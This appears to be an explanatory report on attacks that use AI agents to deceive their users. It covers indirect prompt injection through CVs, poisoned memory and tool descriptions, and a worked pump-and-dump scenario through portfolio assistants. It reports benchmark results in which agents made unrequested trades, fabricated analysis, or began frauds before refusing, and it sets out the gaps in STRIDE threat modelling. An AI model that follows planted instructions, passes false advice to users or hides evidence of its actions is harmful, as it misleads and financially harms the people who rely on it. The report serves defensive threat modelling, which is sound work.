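# Attacks that exploit people's trust in AI agents, and threat models that include human behaviour

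## How an attacker can reach a person through an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by reading sources, keeping memory and using tools. For example, an agent asked to find the cheapest train to Lyon searches timetables, compares fares and recommends one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from four other countries co-wrote, warns that an agent's sources, memory and tools each give an attacker another way into the system.

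Most research on agent security examines what an attacker can make the agent do. An attacker may also use the agent to get its user to do something, such as buy a share at the wrong moment. The user is entitled to place that order and does so willingly, so the order involves no unauthorised access. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this agent-mediated deception, in which a manipulated agent deceives the user who relies on it.

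Whether an organisation prepares for such an attack depends largely on its threat model, a structured account of what a system is, what could go wrong with it and what its makers will do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, bases the process on four questions: "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going ..." and "Did we do a good enough job?" Teams often answer the first with a diagram of how data moves through the system. For an email assistant, the four answers might be that the program reads an inbox and drafts replies, that a stranger's email could make it forward private messages, that it will send nothing without the owner's approval, and that a tester will try to get round that safeguard.

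In threat modeling, the answer to "What are we working on?" limits the answers to "What can go wrong?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, points out that people always model threats from some perspective and do it better when they state which. If the diagram of a system stops at the screen where the agent's answer appears, it leaves out the user's decision, and nobody asks what could go wrong there. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, want a wider frame that includes the people around the agents, including operators whom deceptive agents have led to trust too much. Google DeepMind researchers' list of traps for agents also has a separate class for traps that involve the human in the loop, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*.

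### From a planted text to a user's decision

The best-known way to manipulate an agent is indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, to change what it does or says. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the employer's screening agent to rank that applicant first. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They explained that a language model that retrieves outside text does not reliably separate data from instructions, so a sentence in a web page can affect it much as a sentence from the user does. They tested this on Bing Chat, which Microsoft had put in a sidebar of its Edge browser. Text hidden from the human reader of a page steered the chatbot's answers about that page.

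The attack on the user has three steps. First, the attacker influences something the agent takes in. Li and colleagues built examples of each main route. The hidden line in a CV is in material the agent reads. Another example poisons a coding agent's memory, the stored knowledge it consults, so that it suggests a malicious software package. In the third, they added text to the description of a tool used by an AI travel agent, which made the agent inflate a competitor's price. None of these routes requires the attacker to tamper with the user's computer or the underlying model.

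Next the agent gives the user a false recommendation. It is false in that it serves the attacker while appearing to serve the user, though every sentence in it may be true. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is correct. Greshake and colleagues found that a model under injected instructions might search for more evidence to support the planted claim, summarise the results wrongly, or show only some of its sources. The user can then receive a reasoned argument with citations that the attacker didn't have to write.

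Finally, the user hires the candidate, installs the package or books the more expensive ticket. Access controls don't block this, because the user has permission to do it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes the general point that an attacker who directs people's attention, by shaping what they see, when they see it and how it is framed, may change a security outcome without defeating any technical control.

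Any of the steps can fail. The planted text may never reach the agent, the agent may ignore it, or the user may check and decline. Roughly,

P(harm) = P(text reaches agent) × P(agent gives the false advice | text) × P(user acts | advice).

Defenders can lower any of these factors. But earlier research treated the agent as the victim, as Li and colleagues observe, so it addressed the first two factors and not the last, which depends on people.

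### Phishing, hijacked agents and honest mistakes

In phishing, the attacker contacts the person directly, typically with an email made to look as if it came from a bank or a colleague. The recipient did not ask for the email and can easily ignore it, so the attacker has to give them a reason to act. Years of security training have taught people to check the sender's address and to watch for odd links and false urgency.

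Unlike the recipient of a phishing message, the user of an agent chose it, set the task and wants the result, and rejecting that result means doing the job again by hand. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" The familiar warning signs are also missing, because the message comes from the user's own tool, in its usual format, when the user expects it. Greshake and colleagues expected manipulation to work better on material that users find hard to verify, such as long documents or text in another language, which is also the material people are most tempted to delegate. The contrast with phishing is persuasive, but it remains an argument about mindset. The experiment in *Are You Sure?* compared kinds of warning and had no phishing group to compare with the agents.

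An attacker can also use a hijacked agent to do harm directly. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity took every action. The organisation can limit this damage by narrowing the agent's permissions, but that helps much less when the agent only gives advice and a human with full authority carries it out.

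The line between attacks that deceive the user and attacks that make the agent do the harm is not always clear. In one scenario that Li and colleagues built, a mail agent replies to an attacker with private information and then deletes the evidence. They count this as agent-mediated deception because the user trusts the agent throughout, even though the agent performs the harmful act. Approval prompts are another unclear case. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to a family of personal agents, describes consent fatigue, in which people who face repeated permission requests stop reading them. The agent then performs the act, but a person has approved it. For threat modelling, the useful test is whether the attack still works if the user properly checks what the agent presents. If it does not, the user's judgement is part of the system's security and belongs in the threat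 model.

To the user, an accidental error by the agent can look identical to an attack. Language models state wrong prices and cite the wrong clause even when nobody interferes. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish these reliability failures from strategic deception. The distinction matters in practice because accidental errors occur wherever the model is weak, regardless of who profits, while an attacker chooses the error, the moment and often the victim. An agent with an excellent record over thousands of ordinary tasks may therefore still give disastrous advice on the one task that someone has tampered with, and the user could not predict this from its record.

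### Why people accept the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Aviation researchers studied it well before language models existed. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always correct.

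Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that it should have announced. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never followed the aid on these events. Psychologists call missing an event because the aid was silent an error of omission, and following a wrong recommendation an error of commission. A manipulated agent can lead a person to an error of commission by making a false recommendation, or to an error of omission by not reporting a warning it has read.

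The students in the study followed the aid's wrong directions even though they estimated its reliability at about 82%, lower than the actual 94%. Telling users that an agent makes mistakes may therefore do little, because these students already believed that their aid did.

The students were novices and the aid was a crude message box, but the bias has also turned up in experts using language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnostic reasoning showed the bias even when the model was wrong. Better systems may make the bias worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies what engineers call the irony of automation, in which a more capable system gives its overseers less practice and so leaves them less ready for the rare case that needs them.

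Fluent, confident text itself makes an agent's claims more credible. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions along with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Most of the 301 participants lacked the expertise to judge for themselves, as do many people who consult an agent. They overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and the size of the overestimate may well differ with current ones. The effect of length comes from how people read, however, and an attacker can easily exploit it by asking a model for more supporting text.

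The evidence for a third cause is weaker. Researchers have long held that people treat conversational systems as social partners, with the same manners and trust they would give a person. In the classic 1994 study, a computer tutored participants and praised its own teaching, and participants then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer scored it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical computer in another room scored it 4.5. The first group may have been too polite to criticise the computer directly.

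Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, compared with 20 in the original. Both groups rated the computer 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Participants who were used to networked machines may also have assumed that the two computers shared their answers, and so been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still expects the effect to hold for chatbots, which are newer and give much richer social cues than a 1990s desktop did. That expectation is plausible but not a finding, so an explanation of why users believe a manipulated agent should rely more on automation bias and fluency.

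### Appropriate reliance

Skitka's results suggest that people should not simply trust agents less. Over all 100 events, including the twelve on which the aid failed, students with the aid responded correctly 88.67 times on average, and students without it 83.68 times. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* also notes that people working with a diagnostic aid usually do worse than a highly reliable aid would do alone, and that some of them use it less than they should.

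Appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, is a better design goal than maximum acceptance. Mirsky and colleagues draw this contrast and warn that a language model can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it is competent. These qualities are therefore poor cues for deciding when to rely on it.

A little arithmetic shows how an attacker upsets the balance. Suppose an agent is right with probability p, that following right advice gains the user G, and that following wrong advice loses L. Following it without checking beats ignoring it when

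p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If an agent is right 94% of the time, relying on it without checking is worthwhile on average as long as a wrong answer does less than about sixteen times as much harm as a right one does good. This is nearly always true when choosing a restaurant. An attacker who tampers with one answer in a thousand barely changes the agent's overall reliability, but can pick an answer where an error would do enormous harm, such as one about a large transfer or an irreversible trade. The sensible response is to check answers according to the stakes of each decision, and not to check restaurant choices.

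It also matters where people get the information they use to check an agent. When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote models' explanations so that the wording matched the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps with unintentional errors but much less with manipulation, because an attacker who controls what the agent recommends may also control how confident it sounds.

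## A badly timed trade, step by step

Share trading is a useful example because anyone can work out who gains and who loses. The trade below is invented, with round numbers and no fees. It is a variant of the pump and dump, an old fraud in which someone buys a share, spreads false good news to raise its price, and sells to the people who believed the news.

The attacker buys 100,000 shares in a small company at $1.25 each, for $125,000. Few people trade the shares on a normal day, so a small burst of orders can move the price a long way. The attacker then publishes a false story on websites that are read by portfolio assistants, AI agents that follow news about their users' investments and suggest trades. According to the story, a larger company will announce a bid for the small one within the hour, at $3.00 a share.

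Twenty users receive a recommendation to buy at once. The price is now $2.00, and the attacker is offering their whole holding at that price. Each user spends $10,000 on 5,000 shares, so together they buy all 100,000. No bid comes, the price returns to $1.25, and each user's shares are worth $6,250.

Loss per user = 5,000 × ($2.00 − $1.25) = $3,750

Loss of all twenty = 20 × $3,750 = $75,000

Attacker's gain = $200,000 − $125,000 = $75,000

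The last two figures match because the users bought every share from the attacker. In a real market, the price would climb as orders arrived, some users would pay less than $2.00, and other shareholders would sell as it rose and get some of the money.

The attack can work even if most people aren't fooled. If the assistants of 200 users read the story, half of the assistants pass it on, and a fifth of the users who get the advice act on it, twenty users will buy. A user who declines costs the attacker very little, because the unsold shares are still worth roughly what they paid for them.

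### What the user sees and what the logs record

| Step | What the user sees | What the logs record | What a check could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker buys at $1.25 | Nothing | Ordinary purchases in the attacker's brokerage account | One buyer building a large holding in a thinly traded share |
| The attacker publishes the story | Nothing | The assistant's visit to a public web page | No matching announcement from either company |
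| The assistant recommends buying | A message in the usual app, with a source and a reason to hurry | The recommendation and, if the provider keeps them, the pages behind it | A claim that rests on one source, and a price already up 60% |
| The user buys at $2.00 | The normal order form and confirmation | A correct login, a familiar device, enough money and a valid order | A cluster of buy orders in a share that hardly trades |
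| The price returns to $1.25 | A loss of $3,750 | A fall in the market price | The attacker's sale, soon after the story appeared |

Nothing in the broker's log distinguishes this order from one that the user placed after reading a newspaper. *OWASP ASI09*, a guide to a similar threat by the security vendor PointGuard AI, goes further and describes a human who performs the final, audited action while the agent's role stays "invisible to forensics". That is true of the broker's log but not of every case, because the company that runs the assistant can keep a record of what the assistant read and recommended. An investigator with both records could trace the order back to the false story. But two different companies hold the records, and neither has a reason to compare them until somebody complains. The user may well put a loss on a small company's shares down to bad luck and not complain.

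The most useful checks come before the order, and none requires knowing that an attacker has misled the assistant. The user could look for the bid on the companies' announcement pages. The assistant could show the price rise next to its recommendation. The broker, which sees all its customers' orders, might notice several people suddenly buying the same obscure share, although it would see less if the twenty users had accounts at different firms. A missing announcement, a price rise and a cluster of orders can also occur when the news is real, because real bids leak early and real news attracts many buyers. These signals therefore justify a pause or a question to the customer more easily than a refusal.

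### Why timing makes trades suitable for this attack

Advice about a trade can be true in general but harmful at a particular moment. "This company is a plausible takeover target" might be true for years. It could justify buying at $1.25, but not buying from the attacker at $2.00. Once the price has started to move, the attacker could do without the invented bid. An assistant that correctly reports a 60% rise on heavy trading, but omits that neither company has announced anything, could lead to the same order.

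The deception also needs to last only until the orders go through. A user who learns an hour later that there is no bid already owns the shares and can sell them only at whatever the market price is by then, whereas a user who books an overpriced hotel can often cancel the next morning.

Urgency deprives the user of the time to check, and in a market the urgency is believable. Suppose that the user thinks the story has a probability p of being true. If it is true, the shares rise to $3.00 and the user gains $5,000. If it is false, the user loses $3,750. Buying looks worthwhile when

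p × $5,000 > (1 − p) × $3,750,

which is the case when p is above about 43%. Anyone who generally trusts the assistant will easily pass that mark. Waiting for the official announcement would remove the risk, but it would remove the profit too, since the price would jump as soon as the bid became public. The attacker sets these terms. With a promised bid of $4.00, a user would need to think the story only 27% likely, so a bigger lie can win over a more sceptical reader, as long as it doesn't make the story much less believable.

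Securities regulators have long treated urgency as a warning sign. In September 2026, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA, 2026) told investors that AI changes how scams look, but that scammers still rely on "pressure tactics, fake promises, and misplaced trust". The Alabama Securities Commission's *Investor Alert AI and Investment Fraud* (2024) advises people to take time to verify even an urgent plea independently. That advice is about scammers who impersonate a relative or friend, and a sudden demand for money from either is suspicious in itself. An urgent message from a portfolio assistant is less suspicious, because passing on time-sensitive news is part of its job.

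### The ElizaOS case

Published scenarios about trading agents contain most of the parts of this attack, but in them the agent usually places the trade. One comes from the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. The guide applies OWASP's list of agent threats to systems in which several agents work together. One of its cases is ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that people use for tasks such as trading and portfolio analysis, as *AI Agents in Cryptoland* (2025) explains.

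*Case Studies*, a separate project's summary of the guide, lists four main threats to ElizaOS, all presented as plausible scenarios rather than real incidents. A malicious plugin steals an agent's credentials. A thief obtains the private keys to an agent's cryptocurrency wallet and drains the funds. An agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps submitting transactions, each with a fee. Several agents react independently to the same market signals and set off a feedback loop that crashes a token's price.

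The crash is the closest of the four to the constructed trade, since it also involves many agents responding to the same information and a sharp price move. But it happens by accident, and nobody deceives a user. The project's *Threat Taxonomy* includes a category that would fit the constructed trade, "human trust manipulation", which it defines as exploiting people's over-reliance on AI outputs. The ElizaOS summary doesn't apply this category, probably because its agents hold the wallet keys and trade on their own, which leaves no user decision to manipulate. The summary's main recommendation, hard spending limits and automatic stops, also suits an agent that spends money rather than one that only gives advice.

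### When the agent places the trade itself

The most detailed evidence on trading agents comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (May 2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built working imitations of more than 50 services, including the share-trading app Robinhood, Yahoo Finance, Gmail and PayPal, so that agents could trade and send payments without real money. One of their scenarios closely resembles the constructed trade, with false news and a cheap share, but no person has to be persuaded. A fake headline announces that the US securities regulator has halted trading in one company and tells readers to switch any pending orders to another. The agent then buys a share priced at $6.33 instead of one worth about $75.

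This difference changes which defences work. When an agent buys the wrong share, its order conflicts with what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the details of every action with the user's original instruction. In the constructed trade, that comparison would show no mismatch, because the broker bought the 5,000 shares at $2.00 that the user asked for. A broad standing instruction would cause the same problem for an agent that trades by itself. If the user had told it to buy whenever it found a likely takeover, buying on the false story would follow the instruction.

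The finance part of DTap has 600 tasks. In 200 of them, the agent does ordinary work, such as reviewing a portfolio, with no attack. In another 200, a malicious user tries to make the agent commit fraud. In the remaining 200, the user is honest but the agent encounters material that someone else has planted. These are the most relevant to the constructed trade.

An automated attacker revised each attack up to ten times until it worked on an agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers then tried the same attacks on other models. A program judged the outcome by inspecting the simulated accounts, for example to see whether a trade had gone through. The success rates are for attacks that had already worked once, so an attacker's first attempt would presumably succeed less often.

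The attacks on honest users fall into 13 categories. Five of them alter share trades: the agent sells when it should buy or the reverse, buys a different share, inflates the quantity, or makes an unrequested purchase or sale. Others involve unrequested options trades, excessive trading, or selling the whole portfolio and sending the money away. Analysis manipulation is the category closest to the constructed trade. In these attacks, the agent puts fabricated data or misleading risk figures into a research report or an email to a client.

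The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The framework is the software around the model, which connects it to its tools.

| Model and framework | Inflated quantity | Reversed trade | Analysis manipulation | All 13 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 80.0 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | – | – | – | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 60.0 | 73.3 | 38.9 | 40.4 |
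| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 33.3 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 60.0 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 53.3 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 53.3 | 53.3 | 38.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | – | – | – | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 26.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

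Models vary widely in how often the attacks succeed against them, and their skill at ordinary tasks doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's framework and Claude Opus 4.6 on Claude Code both completed about 97% of the ordinary finance tasks, but the attacks worked about 40% of the time on the first and less than 1% of the time on the second. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the range between models probably matters more than any single figure.

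Chen and colleagues found that attacks worked best when the harmful action resembled what the agent was already going to do. Across the nine combinations of model and framework with full results, inflating a quantity succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, since the agent was already placing an order and only had to get one number wrong. Selling the whole portfolio and sending the money away succeeded only 3.2% of the time. False analysis should also be fairly easy to get from an agent that is already writing a report, and those attacks succeeded about 32% of the time on average. The few attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.6 all corrupted something it wrote to people, either an analysis or a scam message, rather than a trade. These few cases suggest that an agent can be very hard to push into a bad trade and still sometimes give bad advice.

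One DTap result makes the constructed trade seem less likely to work. With GPT models on OpenAI's framework, attacks that put false text in the descriptions of the agent's tools succeeded 47% to 55% of the time, while attacks that only planted material in places such as web pages and emails succeeded 1% to 4% of the time. A false news story belongs to the second group. But most of these tests required the agent to do something its user hadn't asked for. In the constructed trade, the assistant only has to pass on a story as news, which is its normal job, and the story need not contain any hidden instruction for a filter to find. The low rates may therefore understate the danger of false news, which DTap doesn't test separately.

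In the tests with malicious users, GPT models often started carrying out a fraud before refusing to continue. In one pump-and-dump task, GPT-5.2 placed six trades and then stopped with a safety disclaimer. Of the 139 attacks that failed against GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's framework, 38% still led to at least one harmful action, such as a trade or a misleading email. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 5%. A benchmark that counted only completed frauds would leave out these harmful actions.

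### Whether a person would have agreed

None of these tests include human participants. An analysis manipulation attack succeeds when false data reaches a report or an email, and the test ends there. Suppose a portfolio assistant passed on the takeover story as often as GPT-5.4 produced false analysis, about 44% of the time. If 200 assistants read the story, 88 people would receive the advice, and the attacker would need 20 of them, or 23%, to buy. DTap's results can't show whether 23% is realistic.

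Leaving the user out of the tests could make the results look either too alarming or too reassuring. A user who asks for 25 shares and then has to confirm an order for 250 has a good chance of noticing, so some of the successful trade attacks would fail in practice. But a confident report of a takeover bid contains no such discrepancy for the user to notice.

Surveys give a rough idea of how willing people are to act on such advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, carried out a survey in July 2026 for its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (2026). The respondents were 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, according to Panayi, in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media*. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 46% for the press. International Adviser's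 *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* adds that 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. The share who would follow a particular urgent tip with $10,000 could be lower, because people may be more careful with real money than in a questionnaire, or higher, because they may be less careful when they are in a hurry.

### What regulators tell investors

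The FCA's main concern in that survey was that people misunderstand how the law protects them. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose AI tools, but 44% of respondents believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if the advice turned out badly. In October 2026, the FCA urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026).

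Other warnings focus on accidental errors. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2025) cautions that AI tools offering trading ideas may use outdated, incorrect or incomplete information, and tells investors, "You could lose money by relying on these tools alone." This advice is also sound when an attacker has manipulated the assistant.

Regulators also warn about fraudsters who use AI. The FCA (2026) reported in November that a third of UK adults had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) reported that scams involving AI had risen by almost 400% in a year. These figures cover any scam involving AI, such as a fake advertisement, so they don't measure how often someone manipulates an investor's own assistant.

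In November the FCA advised people to check that a firm is legitimate before investing. That would stop many scams, but in the constructed trade the broker is legitimate and the company exists. Checking the assistant's sources, which 86% of the young investors knew they should do, might not help either. A user who clicked on the link would find the attacker's story, which would match the assistant's account of it. To learn anything new, the user would have to find the two companies' official announcements without using the link, and be willing to miss the first hour of a genuine bid.

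## What STRIDE covers and where it leaves out the user

The user's order in the takeover example passed every check, so the broker had no reason to stop it. The portfolio assistant's developers had an earlier chance to prevent it, when they were designing the assistant and could ask what might go wrong. Microsoft engineers developed STRIDE, a common method for answering that question. Its name is an acronym for six classes of threat, each of which violates one property that a secure system should have. The descriptions in this table follow *Threat modeling framework*, part of Microsoft's training material.

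| Class | What it means | Property it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability |
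| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation |

### How a STRIDE analysis works

The team first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows where information comes from, what handles it and where it ends up. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses four kinds of element in the diagram. A process is a running program, a data store is a file or database, and a data flow is information moving from one place to another. An external entity, which they call an interactor, is a person or outside service that supplies or receives data. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, which separate the parts the team trusts from those it does not.

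For each element, the team then asks which of the six classes could affect it and looks for a way to prevent or limit every threat it finds. It repeats this until it is comfortable with the threats that remain. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) adds a final verification step.

Hernan and colleagues use the example of a fictional company, Fabrikam, whose salespeople send their accounts over the internet to a server that produces weekly reports. Someone could tamper with the data on its way to the server, so the team consults a list of ways this can happen. A question on the list about protection against replayed messages leads them to an attack they had missed, in which a salesperson submits the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. Prompts like this are the method's main strength. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) reports that the company used to ask its staff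 to brainstorm threats, and found that they did much better with some structure.

In early meetings, Microsoft's teams looked for a threat of every class against every element. They later realised that some combinations make no sense. For instance, a data store only holds data, so it has no privileges for an attacker to raise. They therefore moved to STRIDE-per-element, which pairs each kind of element with the classes that apply to it. The table below gives the pairings from Hernan and colleagues, with one addition from *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a 2007 blog post by Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman.

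| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | – | Yes | Osterman's addition | Yes | Yes | – |
| Data flow | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |

Osterman added repudiation for data stores because some hold logs, and an attacker might flood a log with entries so they could later deny an action.

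### What the method asks about a person

STRIDE treats a person who uses the system as an external entity, and only two of its six threat classes apply to external entities. These are spoofing, because an attacker can impersonate a person, and repudiation, because a person can deny having done something. Osterman reasons that an external entity could be anything, including a human being, so the other four classes "don't really make sense" for it.

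Both of these classes describe threats that people pose to the system. Spoofing here means somebody pretending to be the user, and repudiation means the user lying about what they did. Neither covers somebody misleading the user. In the Fabrikam example, Hernan and colleagues draw everything on the salespeople's side as external entities because an attacker on that side can do anything, so the server should trust nothing that comes from it. This is sound advice for a server that collects sales figures.

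They add that a complete threat model would also treat the server as the outsider. For the portfolio assistant, that means drawing the user's side as the system and the assistant as an external entity. The table then lists only spoofing and repudiation for the assistant. The team would ask whether a fake app could pose as the assistant and whether the provider could deny having made a recommendation, but it still wouldn't ask what happens when the genuine assistant recommends the wrong share.

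### The takeover trade under STRIDE

STRIDE covers the start of the attack better. The diagram would show news sites as external entities, the assistant as a process, and a data flow between them that crosses a trust boundary. The table lists tampering as a threat to data flows, so the team would check for it here. If the attacker broke into a newspaper's website and altered an article, that would clearly be tampering. If they instead posted the story on a site that accepts anyone's contributions, they would have changed nothing without authorisation, and a team that applied the definition strictly might not consider the threat further.

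Hidden instructions fit STRIDE more easily than false news does. The 2007 chart defines tampering as modifying data or code, and an instruction that changes what the assistant does has much the same effect as modified code. A false story that the assistant believes could count as spoofing if it poses as an announcement from the company, and the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), a threat list from April 2025, classifies the manipulation of users as spoofing. Noticing the threat matters more than labelling it, and Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology". A careful team could write down that false news might reach the assistant, and stop the attack by having the assistant report a bid only if one of the companies has announced it.

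If the false story still gets through, STRIDE helps little at the next stage, when the user places the trade. The user logged in as themselves, so authentication holds. The order reached the broker as the user entered it, so integrity holds. Nobody read private data or overloaded a server, and the user had permission to trade. Non-repudiation also holds, but it works against the user, because the log can be used to prove that they placed the order that lost them $3,750.

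Elevation of privilege comes closest to describing what happened, since the attacker had no right to trade in the user's account but still caused a trade there. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an AI agent can become one, but in the takeover trade the confused deputy is the user. STRIDE's control for elevation of privilege is authorisation, and checking whether the user may buy shares would not have stopped the trade, because the user is allowed to buy them.

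A STRIDE analysis therefore gives the team reason to keep planted text away from the agent and to make the agent resist it, but no reason to estimate how likely the user is to act on bad advice or to put a check between the advice and the order.

### Why the user's decision is missing

These methods may leave out the user because they protect properties of systems. Hernan and colleagues argue that designers need some idea of what security success looks like, and define it with the six properties. Research on language models often uses fewer properties. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and sorts the threats by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Neither scheme has an obvious category for a user's loss on a bad trade.

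This explains the omission but doesn't make it unavoidable, because what counts as a violation depends partly on how each property is defined. Hernan and colleagues take integrity to mean that only appropriate people change data, and only in appropriate ways. FIRST, a US non-profit that maintains a system for scoring software flaws, defines it as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information". A false recommendation violates integrity under FIRST's definition even if nobody altered a record.

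A team can also start from the harm. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) applied STRIDE-per-element to a healthcare agent and then asked how an attacker could reach goals such as interfering with medical procedures. In one example, an attacker hides an instruction in an outside source and the model recommends a drug that the patient should not take. They rate the impact of each attack by the harm to patients. They rate its likelihood by how much the attacker must know about the hospital's procedures and how technically difficult the attack is, but not by how often a clinician would follow the recommendation.

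STRIDE may also leave out the user because people are in a part of the diagram that the team can't change. Microsoft's *External entity* calls an external entity "the no control element" and gives a user as an example. It tells the team to record whether the entity is internal or external, whether it is human, and how the system handles its authentication and authorisation. The list doesn't include what the person knows or how they are likely to respond.

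A team's lack of control over the user's decision is a weak reason to leave it out. The team doesn't control attackers either, but it plans for what they might do. It also controls much of what the user sees, including whether a price rise appears beside the recommendation. Hernan and colleagues make a similar point about an example database, which their first diagram showed receiving data but nobody reading it. They warn that a designer might call the reader "out of scope" even though the reader is in scope for security. The same argument applies to advice, because an assistant gives it so that somebody will act on it.

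Behaviour is also harder to specify than software. A program given the same input usually does the same thing, but one investor will check a rumour and another will not. However, threat modelling doesn't need exact predictions. Nagaraja and Bahsi score likelihood from 1 to 5, and Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody has a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Experiments can also supply rough figures for behaviour. In Skitka's flight simulation, students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about two times in three.

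Organisations often leave behaviour to staff training instead. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor distinguishes between remembering a lesson and recognising new situations where it applies. Training has to achieve both. Someone who has learned to inspect links in suspicious emails may remember the lesson and still not think of it when their assistant recommends a share. A private investor using an app at home may have had no training. A team that relies on training should list it as a defence in the threat model and ask how well it works, as it would for a filter or a password rule.

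### Threat models that assume a trusted user

Another reason research on AI agents leaves out the user is that many threat models assume the user is trusted. For example, *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) assumes that users are trusted, that outside sources are not, and that the agent is "honest but vulnerable". In its threat model, an attacker can put anything into the sources they control but cannot directly modify the user.

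Trusting the user in this sense is reasonable, because it means assuming that the user isn't the attacker, which is true in the takeover trade. Gao and colleagues' definition of a successful attack excludes the trade. The planted text must work as an instruction, influence which tool the agent uses, and make the agent depart from what the user wanted. In their main illustration, a user asks the agent to read a harmless file, and a hidden instruction makes it open a private security key instead. But a portfolio assistant that passes on a false story as news has used its tools just as the user wanted.

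Their defence, AttnLocate, has the same limit. While a language model produces an answer, it gives more weight to some parts of the text it has read than to others. AttnLocate uses those weights to find the passage that led the agent to use a particular tool. It then blames an attack if

authority of the passage's source < authority required for the action.

A web page has no authority to make an agent open a security key, so AttnLocate can flag that action. In tests, it caught 93.4% of malicious actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. Applying the same rule to advice would be difficult, because the user wants news to influence what the assistant recommends. AttnLocate would let the false story through if news sites had the authority to do that, and would flag genuine news as well if they didn't.

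### Attack catalogues and severity scores

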